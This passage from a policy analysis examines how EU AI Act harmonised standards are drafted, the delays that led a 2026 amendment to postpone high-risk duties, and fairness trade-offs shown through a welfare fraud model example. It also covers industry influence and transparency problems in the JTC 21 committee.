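The strength of the objection depends mainly on how much the law leaves open. When an essential requirement is precise, checking a standard against it constrains the committee, which only fills in details. But if the law requires "appropriate" accuracy, very different standards could all satisfy it, and the committee largely chooses between them. EN 18286 is a fairly easy case because it mostly concerns how a company organises itself. The objection will be more serious for standards on how providers should deal with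 bias or what level of risk they should accept.

### The late standards and the 2026 amendment

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only finished standard and the rest as still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models. It directs developers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

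The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. As that date approached, providers faced general legal requirements without the standards that would have specified how to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment tying the start of these duties to the availability of standards and other support. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the duties would then have applied after a transition period, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses.

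Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, which include most of the systems that worry rights groups, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals of this amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cite the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, as reasons for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The postponement was therefore due to delays by governments as well as by JTC 21.

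Fixed dates clearly benefit the people the Act protects. Under the Commission's proposal, the start of a claimant's protections would have depended partly on how fast a private committee worked. Now the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. The committee's lateness still helped delay those protections by 16 months, which gives some support to the critics' complaint about venue. The legislators were not legally required to wait, since the Act's requirements can apply without standards, but they decided that enforcing them that way would cost companies too much.

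The delay may last longer for systems already in use. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers therefore have some incentive to launch early.

Unlike critics of the amendment who want stricter rules, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the amendment only gives the EU more time. It also increases the EU's reliance on standards, because it obliges the Commission to request new ones that would help manufacturers comply with the Act and product law together.

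### Softer routes in the United States and elsewhere

American law has no general equivalent of citation in the Official Journal. The best-known American document is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, which divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is easier to audit because it sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets them. Both documents acquire force when a buyer, a legislature or a court refers to them.

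Procurement is the simplest route, because a government does not need a new law to decide what it will buy. In 2023 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draw on the NIST framework when they wrote guidelines for buying and using generative AI. A company that wants to sell to the state then has a reason to follow the framework, and may find it easier to do so for all its customers.

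Private contracts can also make a voluntary standard binding. A bank might require its software supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the supplier might require the same of the firm that built its model. If the supplier loses the certificate, the bank can claim breach of contract. A city welfare office could likewise require tests of a fraud model's error rates before paying for it. From a rights perspective, the weakness is that usually only the parties who signed a contract can enforce it. A welfare claimant whose payments stop would therefore usually have no claim under the contract, even if the supplier broke its promise to the city.

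Some American states have made following the documents a condition of *safe harbours*, legal provisions that protect a company from liability if it meets certain requirements. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, before later changes, offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation if it also followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a similar defence to a company that discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

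Like the EU's presumption, these defences improve a company's position against a regulator if it follows a technical document. But the American route involves less public control. The Commission checks a harmonised standard against the law before citing it, whereas a legislature that protects users of the "latest version" of a framework trusts whoever writes the next version. The same document can have very different legal weight in different places. ISO/IEC 42001 could support a defence under Colorado's 2024 law, while the Commission found that it did not meet the Act's requirement for quality management.

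The effect of a safe harbour depends on who can sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Colorado and Texas laws, so their defences do not directly defeat an injured person's claim under those laws. Since 2018, however, an Ohio data security law has given companies that follow a recognised security framework, including NIST's, a defence against certain lawsuits by people harmed in data breaches. If a state extended that model to AI, a company's compliance with a voluntary framework could deprive a wronged claimant of a remedy.

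Even without a statute, a standard can matter in a negligence case, where a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A claimant can cite a well-known standard that the company ignored, and the company can cite one that it followed, but neither argument is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats with no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. An American court held the owners liable even though few other tug owners supplied radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a company that followed the NIST framework could still be negligent if a cheap and obvious test would have revealed that its model was flagging the wrong people.

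## Whether a fundamental right can become a technical requirement

A court can decide afterwards that following a standard was not enough. The complaint about content concerns an earlier moment, when a committee has to turn a right such as equal treatment into something an engineer can build and an auditor can check. The critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To apply a fundamental right, someone has to weigh it against other interests in the particular case.
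2. A technical standard has to consist of general requirements that an auditor can check.
3. A standard about a right must therefore either fix the balance in advance, often without anyone noticing, or require only that the company follow a procedure.
4. In both cases, a company can meet the standard without respecting the right.

### Balancing and checking

Legal practice supports the first premise well. Under the European Commission's *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025), officials preparing new EU measures should gather data on whether a limit on a right is necessary and proportionate, and look for less intrusive alternatives.

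But those officials balance rights for a whole law, before anyone has brought a case. Legislatures often balance rights in general terms, for example when they decide how long the police may hold a suspect without charge. And a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no balancing. So the first premise is too strong. A more defensible version is that rights can be balanced in general terms if someone with authority does it and a court can reopen the question when the facts are unusual. The critics' argument then depends partly on what authority a standards committee has.

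The second premise is better supported. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Commission's research centre wants the AI Act standards to contain a few requirements that apply across systems and sectors, with sector-specific rules only when strictly necessary. A rule meant for both exam scoring and welfare fraud can't go into much detail about either.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft of the quality management standard, requires a provider to translate the law into explicit features that designers can use. The resulting requirements must be complete, unambiguous, possible to verify or validate, and "not in conflict with each other".

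Rights often conflict, however. To find out whether a fraud model wrongly flags people from an ethnic minority more often than others, the provider needs to know who belongs to that minority, and claimants may have good reasons not to tell a welfare office. Collecting the data would serve equality but intrude on privacy, and the provider has to resolve that conflict before it can write a list of requirements that satisfies the draft.

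### Two groups and one fraud model

A standard could fix a balance without anyone noticing. Suppose the welfare office has two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 300 fraudsters in the first and 100 in the second. The model flags 60 per cent of the fraudsters in each group, which is 180 people in the first and 60 in the second. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it flags are guilty, so it flags 300 people in all in the first group and 100 in the second.

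The model treats the two groups alike by those two measures, but it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 innocent claimants in the first group (17.1 per cent) and 40 of the 900 in the second (4.4 per cent). An innocent claimant in the first group is therefore almost four times as likely as one in the second to have her payments stopped.

This follows from the definitions. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of the group that has committed fraud. Let *t* be the detection rate, the share of fraudsters the model flags, and *v* its precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty. In a group of *N* people the model correctly flags *t* × *p* × *N*. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* innocent people gives the wrongful-flag rate *f*:

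f = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

The rate of wrongful flags is 0.6 × (0.4/0.6) × (0.3/0.7), or 0.171, for the first group and 0.6 × (0.4/0.6) × (0.1/0.9), or 0.044, for the second. Only the last factor differs, and it depends on the group's base rate, not the model. When base rates differ, a model can equalise detection, precision and wrongful flags together only if it never flags an innocent person or never catches a guilty one.

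Better engineering would wrongly flag far fewer people, but the risk would remain unequal. If precision rose to 90 per cent in both groups and detection stayed the same, the wrongful-flag rates would fall to 2.9 and 0.7 per cent. An honest claimant in the first group would still be almost four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

Statisticians have names for most of these measures. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), the European edition of an international technical report on bias, has separate entries for the first three measures in the table below. The last is the precision measure from the example.

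| Measure | What has to be equal | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | Share of fraudsters flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Predictive equality | Share of innocent people flagged | 17.1% | 4.4% |
| Demographic parity | Share of everyone flagged | 30% | 10% |
| Equal precision | Share of flagged people who are guilty | 60% | 60% |

The report also covers equalised odds, which requires both of the first two. Whether the fraud model passes therefore depends on which row a standard uses.

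Each way of repairing the failures has drawbacks, which affect different people. To achieve predictive equality, the office could raise the score at which it flags members of the first group until it wrongly flags only 31 of them. It would then catch fewer fraudsters in that group, perhaps 90 instead of 180. It would also use different cut-offs for different groups, which may itself be unlawful discrimination if the groups differ by, say, ethnic origin.

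The office could instead lower the cut-off for the second group until it flags 154 innocent people there. The rates would match, but 114 more innocent people would lose their payments and nobody in the first group would be better off. Demographic parity has a similar problem. If the office flagged 200 people in each group, at least 100 of the flags in the second group would be wrong, because that group contains only 100 fraudsters.

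The office could also drop the model and check 400 claimants at random, the same number the model flags. Every claimant would face the same 20 per cent chance of investigation. The office would find about 80 frauds instead of 240 and investigate about 320 honest people instead of 160.

Mathematics can't settle which of these measures to use, and EU discrimination law doesn't specify one. Under that law, an apparently neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is allowed only if a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Whether a model passes this test depends partly on facts that aren't in the table, above all what happens to a person after a flag. A rate of 17.1 per cent might be tolerable if an official merely phones to check an address, but 4.4 per cent might be too high if the office stops the rent money before making any inquiries.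 A standard that required equal precision would pass the model in both situations. By adopting it, the committee would be making a legal and political choice, even though the choice would look statistical.

The example also makes the office's problem easier by assuming that someone knows who is guilty. A real office knows only about the fraud it has found. If its inspectors have spent years investigating the first group more closely, its records could show three times as much fraud there even if the true rates were equal. Every figure in the table would then be unreliable, and someone would have to decide which records to treat as true.

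### What the draft standards ask of providers

The committee has so far avoided imposing a threshold for acceptable risk. The May 2026 draft of the risk standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The text may still change, since the German public enquiry, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November 2026.

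The draft is better suited to rights than ISO's management standards, under which a company's risks can include lost contracts. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes "managing risk faced by organizations" from its scope. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) adds that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

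The method, however, comes from product safety, as the draft's introduction acknowledges. The wording on acceptability closely follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, from which the draft also takes its definition of a risk management file. With a medical device, the patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit, and can often refuse the treatment. In the welfare case, the public saves money while the errors harm honest claimants, so a method for weighing a pacemaker's benefits against its dangers doesn't obviously apply.

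The definition of harm is a further difficulty. The draft quality standard borrows it from an earlier version of the risk standard, and it includes "interference with the fundamental rights" of a person or group. This breadth protects people because it covers even interferences that turn out to be lawful. But rights law asks whether the authority can justify the interference, however rare it is. Under the drafts, an interference is a harm whose risk the provider reduces until it meets the acceptability criteria. The provider therefore writes the criteria that play much of the role justification plays in court.

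The draft risk standard offers guidance on this in Annex C, which covers how the protection of rights varies and how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them. But the annex is "informative", which means that a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

The draft quality standard is more specific about severity. For a risk to rights, the provider has to consider the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether those at risk are children or others whom the system endangers disproportionately. The provider does not have to give any of these a numerical score. The harm to a family that loses its home after a wrongful suspension would count as more severe than the harm to one that gets its money back within a week, as it probably would in court.

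Affected people have a weaker position in the process. The draft states that the provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, which is only a recommendation because the draft uses "shall" for requirements. An example in the same clause describes consulting workers as "essential" when a provider develops a system for recruiting or managing them, but the example is not binding.

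Providers must tell "relevant interested parties" when they discover that a system does not conform. The draft lists market surveillance authorities, outside assessors, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and the organisations using the system. A claimant wrongly flagged by the model is not on the list, so she would have to hear about the fault from the welfare office or a regulator. Where applicable, though, the instructions for use must describe measures that let affected people contribute to monitoring after the system's launch.

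The bias standard, prEN 18283, will matter most for the two-group example, and it is the least advanced of the three. In a summary published by DIN, CEN-CENELEC describe its subject as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The word "including" leaves room for other kinds of bias, so the summary doesn't show that companies alone will decide which bias counts. But the phrase fits badly with discrimination law, under which a practice can be unlawful even if nobody wanted or noticed its effects. If the provider and the welfare office had both specified equal precision, the gap between 17.1 and 4.4 per cent might not be "unwanted" in this sense.

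According to the European Commission's research centre, as cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no other product standards of this type have had to cover fundamental rights. The centre says this creates new challenges for the outside bodies that assess conformity.

The drafts mostly take the procedural option in the critics' dilemma. They require a provider to set criteria, apply them and keep records. This weakens some rights less than the critics suggest, because procedure is a large part of those rights. A fair hearing requires that the claimant can learn what triggered the flag, and a standard on logging can ensure that this information exists. But a provider's internal review cannot replace a hearing, and for equal treatment, a procedure does not settle the main question, whether the system treats people equally. Two providers could follow the draft risk standard conscientiously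 and reach opposite conclusions about the same fraud model.

If the Commission cites the standard, both providers would gain the presumption of conformity, but that covers only the AI Act's requirements and would not bind a court hearing a discrimination claim. The drafts therefore let the provider decide first what equal treatment means, without redefining it for everyone. That decision may stand for a long time if nobody can afford to challenge it.

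### What standards should leave alone

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw this problem in the Commission's first draft of the Act, writing in 2021 that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". They argued that even an ordinary safety standard contains value judgements, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable while the evidence is uncertain, and that fundamental rights made this old problem much harder to ignore.

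Most later proposals try to separate the questions that standards may settle from those they may not. Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer member of France's AI standards commission, wants standards to reflect fundamental rights. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she argues that standards could give providers techniques for working out which rights a system affects and how to reduce the danger to them. But standards should not balance rights against each other or set an acceptable level of infringement, which she regards as matters for the law.

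The draft risk standard formally respects this division, since it sets no levels, but the law doesn't set them either. The AI Act bans some practices and lists others as high-risk, and Ho-Dac treats this classification as the legislature's own balancing. For a system that is high-risk but legal, as the fraud model might be, the Act doesn't give a figure or choose a measure. The provider therefore makes the judgement that Ho-Dac reserves for the law.

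ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, want a legal limit on what standards can cover. Their *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) proposes amending the EU's regulation on standardisation so that harmonised standards may not define or interpret the rights in the EU Charter. The amendment would also exclude ethical values, religion, ideology and matters for employers and unions. ANEC and BEUC took the idea partly from a German standard on the principles of standardisation, so standards bodies have accepted limits of this kind.

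ANEC and BEUC also propose obliging legislators to define their requirements precisely before relying on standards, and having an existing scrutiny board check each proposal. Their example of an imprecise requirement is the Commission's draft of Article 10, which required providers to examine their data for "possible biases" without defining bias. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) similarly doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to make interpretive decisions.

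This proposal has the merit of making the legislature responsible. But the ban would be hard to apply, as ANEC and BEUC partly concede when they write that the line between a technical matter and a legal one can be fine. For example, a clause might tell providers to compare precision across groups. If providers may stop once they pass that test, the clause has in effect decided what the right to equal treatment requires, even though an engineer could say that it only defines a test.

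Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, diagnoses a different problem. Her doctoral thesis combines an analysis of 436 AI ethics charters with a study of standards, including interviews with members of JTC 21. She agrees that standards contain many value choices, even in definitions that look technical. But she argues that standards bodies avoid these choices by keeping their texts general, so the standards repeat the ethics charters that came before the law and are too imprecise to apply. The May 2026 risk draft is more concrete than a charter, since it requires test plans, a risk file and reviews, but her description still fits its treatment of how much interference with a right is too much.

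Gornet blames the attempt to cover every kind of AI with one text, and proposes standards for particular uses. A standard for welfare fraud models could require providers to compare wrongful-flag rates between groups and to test the model on a random sample of claims, so that past inspections don't distort the result. This would help an auditor far more than a general instruction to manage bias, but it would need the sector-specific detail that the Commission's research centre wants to keep to a minimum. More detailed standards also make it easier for a committee to decide something that belongs to a legislature. Gornet seems aware of this danger, since she argues separately that AI standards should not set thresholds.

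### When each company decides for itself

Ho-Dac points out that providers alone are responsible for assessing the risks of their systems, including risks to rights, whether or not a standard sets out how. Keeping rights out of standards therefore leaves that assessment with providers rather than returning it to parliaments and courts. Rights law develops case by case, but companies need to know what to do before a case arises. She therefore sees guidance in standards as a complement to the law, and suggests an additional standard on assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights.

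Without a standard on bias, one provider might report equal precision across groups and call its fraud model fair. Another might test only overall accuracy, and a third might not look at groups. All three could say they had considered discrimination, and a regulator would have no common figures for comparing them. Small companies would probably guess what the law requires, while large ones could hire lawyers to work it out.

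This is a strong reply to anyone who wants standards to avoid rights altogether, but a weaker defence of thresholds. Providers need a common way to measure the gap between the groups, but that need doesn't justify letting a committee decide how large the gap may be. Legislators can't easily avoid the problem either. A law that imposed one fairness measure on hiring, credit and welfare would repeat the committee's mistake, although voters could at least remove the legislators who made it.

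Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt build their proposal around this distinction in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They describe three ways a standards body can handle a hard question of value. It can answer the question itself, but it lacks the democratic legitimacy to do so. It can look for an existing consensus and record it, but where the consensus is thin, the decision passes to developers and users, and the standard creates a false sense of safety. Or it can require disclosure, setting minimum rules for testing, documentation and public reporting while leaving the choice of values to people with the legitimacy to make it, close to where the system will operate.

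For the fraud model, such a standard could require the provider to publish every row of the table for each relevant group, along with the source of its fraud records and the effect of moving the cut-off. The city council could then see, before the welfare office bought the model, that honest people in the first group would face almost four times the risk faced by honest people in the second. It might reject the model, or buy it on condition that nobody loses payments before a hearing. That condition would remove much of the harm without changing either error rate, which no fairness measure in the standard could have done.

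Disclosure also involves value choices. Someone has to decide which groups to compare, and the results won't show how a system treats groups that were left out. Measuring may also require sensitive data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the draft Act let providers use such data to detect bias only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. These choices are narrower than setting a threshold, and outsiders can criticise them more easily if the method is public.

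A bigger difficulty is that disclosure works only if somebody acts on it. A small city may have no one who understands the figures, and a council under pressure to cut spending may understand them and still buy the model. The effect also depends on who sees the information. Under CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, providers write the documentation of their quality system "for an audience of auditors" and keep it available to authorities, whereas Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt want public reporting. Published figures would not restore a claimant's payments, but she could use them as evidence in a discrimination claim, and she could hardly have gathered them herself.

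## Who writes the standards, and who can watch

JTC 21 expects providers to keep detailed records of their decisions, but it publishes neither its minutes nor a list of its members. Some critics say that decisions about rights have moved to a venue where companies have power and the people affected have little. The committee's secrecy makes it difficult to check this by looking at who takes part.

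### Counting the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, from January 2025, tries to reconstruct the membership from outside. The group's researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. They ended up with 143 names.

| Group | People | Share |
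|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else on the list | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the list, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

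Corporate Europe Observatory admits that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to think that some kinds of member advertise their role more than others, but consultants have more reason to do so than civil servants, because mentioning a seat on the committee can win them clients.

The members missing from the list could change the result considerably. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 on the list, companies and consultancies could make up between 39 and 67.5 per cent of the total, and civil society between 6.5 and 35 per cent.

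The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) did not dispute the overall picture. It acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that experts from civil society were "clearly more numerous than for other safety regulations". It gave no figures for other committees, but the claim is plausible, because rights groups have had little reason to join committees on products such as toys or lifts.

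A year later the European Commission gave a different account, telling the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a personal login, and the Commission did not say how many experts had replied.

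Both counts could be right. If "independents" includes consultants, Corporate Europe Observatory's own list roughly matches the questionnaire, because 89 of its 143 people (62 per cent) did not work directly for a company. Which side has the majority may therefore depend on whether 24 consultants count as independent. Outsiders can't tell who pays them, because consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations hire consultants to speak in countries where the corporation has no office.

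A headcount also gives equal weight to people who rarely attend and people who draft. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

### Taking part and voting

Experts draft the standards and national standards bodies vote on them, so a person can have considerable influence over the wording without having a vote, and a voter can have little influence over it.

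EU law gives special access to four organisations: ANEC for consumers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, and Small Business Standards (SBS). Standards officials call them "Annex III organisations", after an annex to the EU's standardisation regulation. CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of training slides, lists what they may do.

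| Participant | In the working groups | In the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| National standards bodies | Appoint experts | Vote |
| Companies and others that join a national body | Can become experts through that body | Help decide how it votes |
| ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS | Experts with the same rights as the others | No vote, but can submit an opinion |
| European Commission | Observers who advise on the law | No vote, but decides later whether to cite the standard |
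| The general public | No access | Can comment during the public enquiry |

Only the four organisations have the right to give an opinion. They can declare a draft "favourable" or "not favourable", and every national body sees this while the ballot is open, but it does not count towards the result. ETUC's part of the slides describes the right as "nice to have", with "limited teeth", and reports that ETUC uses it very little.

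An organisation without a vote can try to persuade the bodies that have one, but CEN and CENELEC have 34 national members, and ETUC points out that it does not have 34 experts to send, one for each. A multinational with offices in several countries can join the national body in each. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries made similar points in a meeting, which looked like a consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager".

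Few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. In France, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, more than half the committee came from industry and 4 per cent from civil society. Britain, which still takes part in CEN and CENELEC despite leaving the EU, had two civil society members out of 89 on its committee. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. The French and British shares for civil society are well below the 9 per cent on the researchers' list for JTC 21 itself, so civil society appears to be weakest in the national committees, which decide the votes. But two countries are a small sample, and both counts may have changed since.

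Governments could help small firms, civil society and academics take part in standard-setting, but many have not. In the European Commission's 2024 survey on national standards bodies, *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)*, eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help these groups.

Employees of large companies also hold influential positions. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Heads of delegation must keep to the position their national committee agreed, which limits their power, but a member of JTC 21 said that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object. The evidence for such influence is mostly anonymous interviews, and other evidence is hard to imagine while the minutes are secret.

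Pressure to finish the late standards has narrowed participation in the process. In October 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the public enquiry vote was positive, though EN 18286 still went to a formal vote. The board also asked the committee to form small groups of "already active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups made their final comments. Some experts objected, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the chair drew up a plan to meet their concerns. Critics who want wider consultation face a difficulty, because it usually takes longer, and late standards helped to postpone the AI Act's protections.

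### What a seat costs

ETUC calls the business model of standardisation "pay to play". A company that takes part gets a return on its investment because it must comply with the standard to sell its products, and compliance is cheaper if the standard resembles what it already does. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who worked on standards for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on a topic such as bias testing can submit it and make it the starting point for everyone else.

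Unlike a company, a trade union has no product to sell once a standard is finished. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards work in all fields, from face masks to wind turbines, and 14 to 17 experts active in committees. Before joining a committee, it asks whether it has the resources to stay for several years.

The EU subsidises the four organisations. According to the Commission, the average annual grants, which cover all standards work, not only AI, are €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. In its evaluation of the system, the Commission concluded that this money covers most of the costs of taking part, but that the organisations still struggle with the length of the process and with fragmented participation at national level. The largest grant goes to SBS, the organisation that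 represents businesses, some of which will be providers under the AI Act.

The four categories also leave people out. The claimant in the welfare example did not buy the fraud model and does not work for the office that uses it, so neither the consumer organisation nor the trade unions clearly speak for her. Some organisations outside the four categories take part, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and 5Rights, a children's rights group. Equality bodies deal with the kind of discrimination that a faulty fraud model might cause, but EU law doesn't guarantee Equinet a seat.

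Newcomers also face practical obstacles. One expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. Galvagna had already identified similar barriers in interviews for the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023, including how long the work takes and how opaque the process is. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not be shared outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. An expert who wanted to ask welfare claimants about a draft clause could therefore describe the problem to them but probably not show them the text. The claimants could read it at the public enquiry, after the working group had settled most of the wording, though in Germany they might have to buy the draft, as with EN 18286.

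The code of conduct, as quoted by the Commission, bars participants from revealing other participants' identity or affiliation when they use meeting information that is not in the official minutes. It allows disclosure with consent. Some accounts exaggerate the secrecy, including Corporate Europe Observatory's, which describes the rule without these limits. Still, the same non-profit expert felt unable to discuss even who was on the committee.

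### Drafts that begin at ISO and IEC

European committees often start from a global text. At the end of 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81 per cent of CENELEC's came from IEC. According to a progress chart that CEN and CENELEC published in 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO and IEC standards, and six of the editors worked for companies.

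Civil society has less access at the international level. The four EU-funded organisations can join any European technical committee automatically but have no such right at ISO. When the ISO and IEC committee on AI met in Sydney in October 2025, ETUC's newsletter reported on the meeting from the committee's documents because none of the newsletter's contributors could attend in person. The most recent figures on who writes ISO standards come from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. People who have worked on both the international and European AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the European one is more diverse.

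Lower-income countries may have little influence over the wording of ISO standards, because that depends on having experts who can attend meetings for years. Each country has one seat, so Kenya's vote would weigh as much as Germany's if both took part, but the vote comes at the end. If European trade unions with EU funding could not get to Sydney, a small national standards body with no AI specialists is unlikely to have done much drafting there. Such a country may later adopt a standard it had no practical say in because its exporters need it.

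### Attempts to open the process

ETUC and SBS started the task group on inclusiveness in January 2023. A trade unionist chairs it, and a representative of ANEC is co-chair. The group publishes the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. It also set out to propose indicators that working groups could use to measure their own inclusiveness, according to CEN and CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024). In April 2025 it helped run an online workshop where the editors of the risk management standard explained its structure to selected civil society groups and heard their views. ETUC (2025) noted that the workshop was by invitation only.

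The newsletter is useful to people outside the committee and is one of the few public records of what the working groups are doing. But the inclusiveness task group's survey of the membership, and the measures it proposed afterwards, are on the closed platform, where outsiders can't read them.

ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. In October 2025 it published a checklist for judging whether an AI standard adequately protects consumers and fundamental rights, and tested it on a case from financial services. SBS has no vote, but it still has influence because it chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286 and is writing the risk standard. In 2026 CEN and CENELEC reached an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The agency's lawyers could warn a working group when a clause strays into interpreting a right, but their advice would not change who votes.

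ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS (2022) had already explained why access might not be enough when they proposed reforms to CEN and CENELEC. They distinguished openness, meaning that a group can take part if it wants to, from inclusiveness, meaning that someone actively helps it to do so effectively.

### Whether participation has changed a draft

The best-documented change concerns ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sits on both the European and the global committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the ISO text and was also the editor of the European project. Others objected that the standard dealt with organisations rather than products. After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, the committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart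 from it where European law required.

The same expert said that nobody on the global committee had challenged ISO's definition of risk until Europeans considered it as a basis for law. JTC 21's risk draft now excludes a company's own risks, so large companies evidently do not always get their way. But the Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. Its power to refuse citation probably mattered more than the presence of civil society, because a standard it would not cite was of little use to anyone who wanted the presumption of conformity.

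There is less evidence that civil society itself influenced the standards. In June 2025 the drafts on risk and quality management went to a ballot within the committee. ETUC's AI group met on 13 June and submitted joint comments, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. It is unclear whether those comments led to the example about consulting workers in the October draft of the quality standard. The example is the kind of passage a trade union would ask for, but it may already have been in the June draft or have come from someone else, and the records that would settle this are confidential.

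Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, but Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, said the impact would be clear only after the votes. There still seems to be no public record linking any binding clause to a rights group's comment.

More participants might not produce stronger clauses, since Gornet found that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid value choices. If a trade union and an employer disagree about how far a system may monitor staff, both can most easily accept a vague sentence, and adding a third party could make it vaguer. Wider representation would then make the committee more legitimate without doing much for the people it is meant to protect.

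### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Returning these decisions to a legislature would not remove corporate influence. Corporate Europe Observatory itself says heavy lobbying severely weakened the AI Act. But voters can find out who their legislators are and how they voted, and the group wanted similar transparency for JTC 21.

In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. In July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that the Commission must make sure the drafting of harmonised standards is open and accountable, because the Court of Justice has held that these standards are part of EU law. It asked for public affiliations for experts, a duty on consultants to name their clients, public minutes and working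 documents, and a better balance of interests.

The Commission answered the request for documents on 28 August. It said that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

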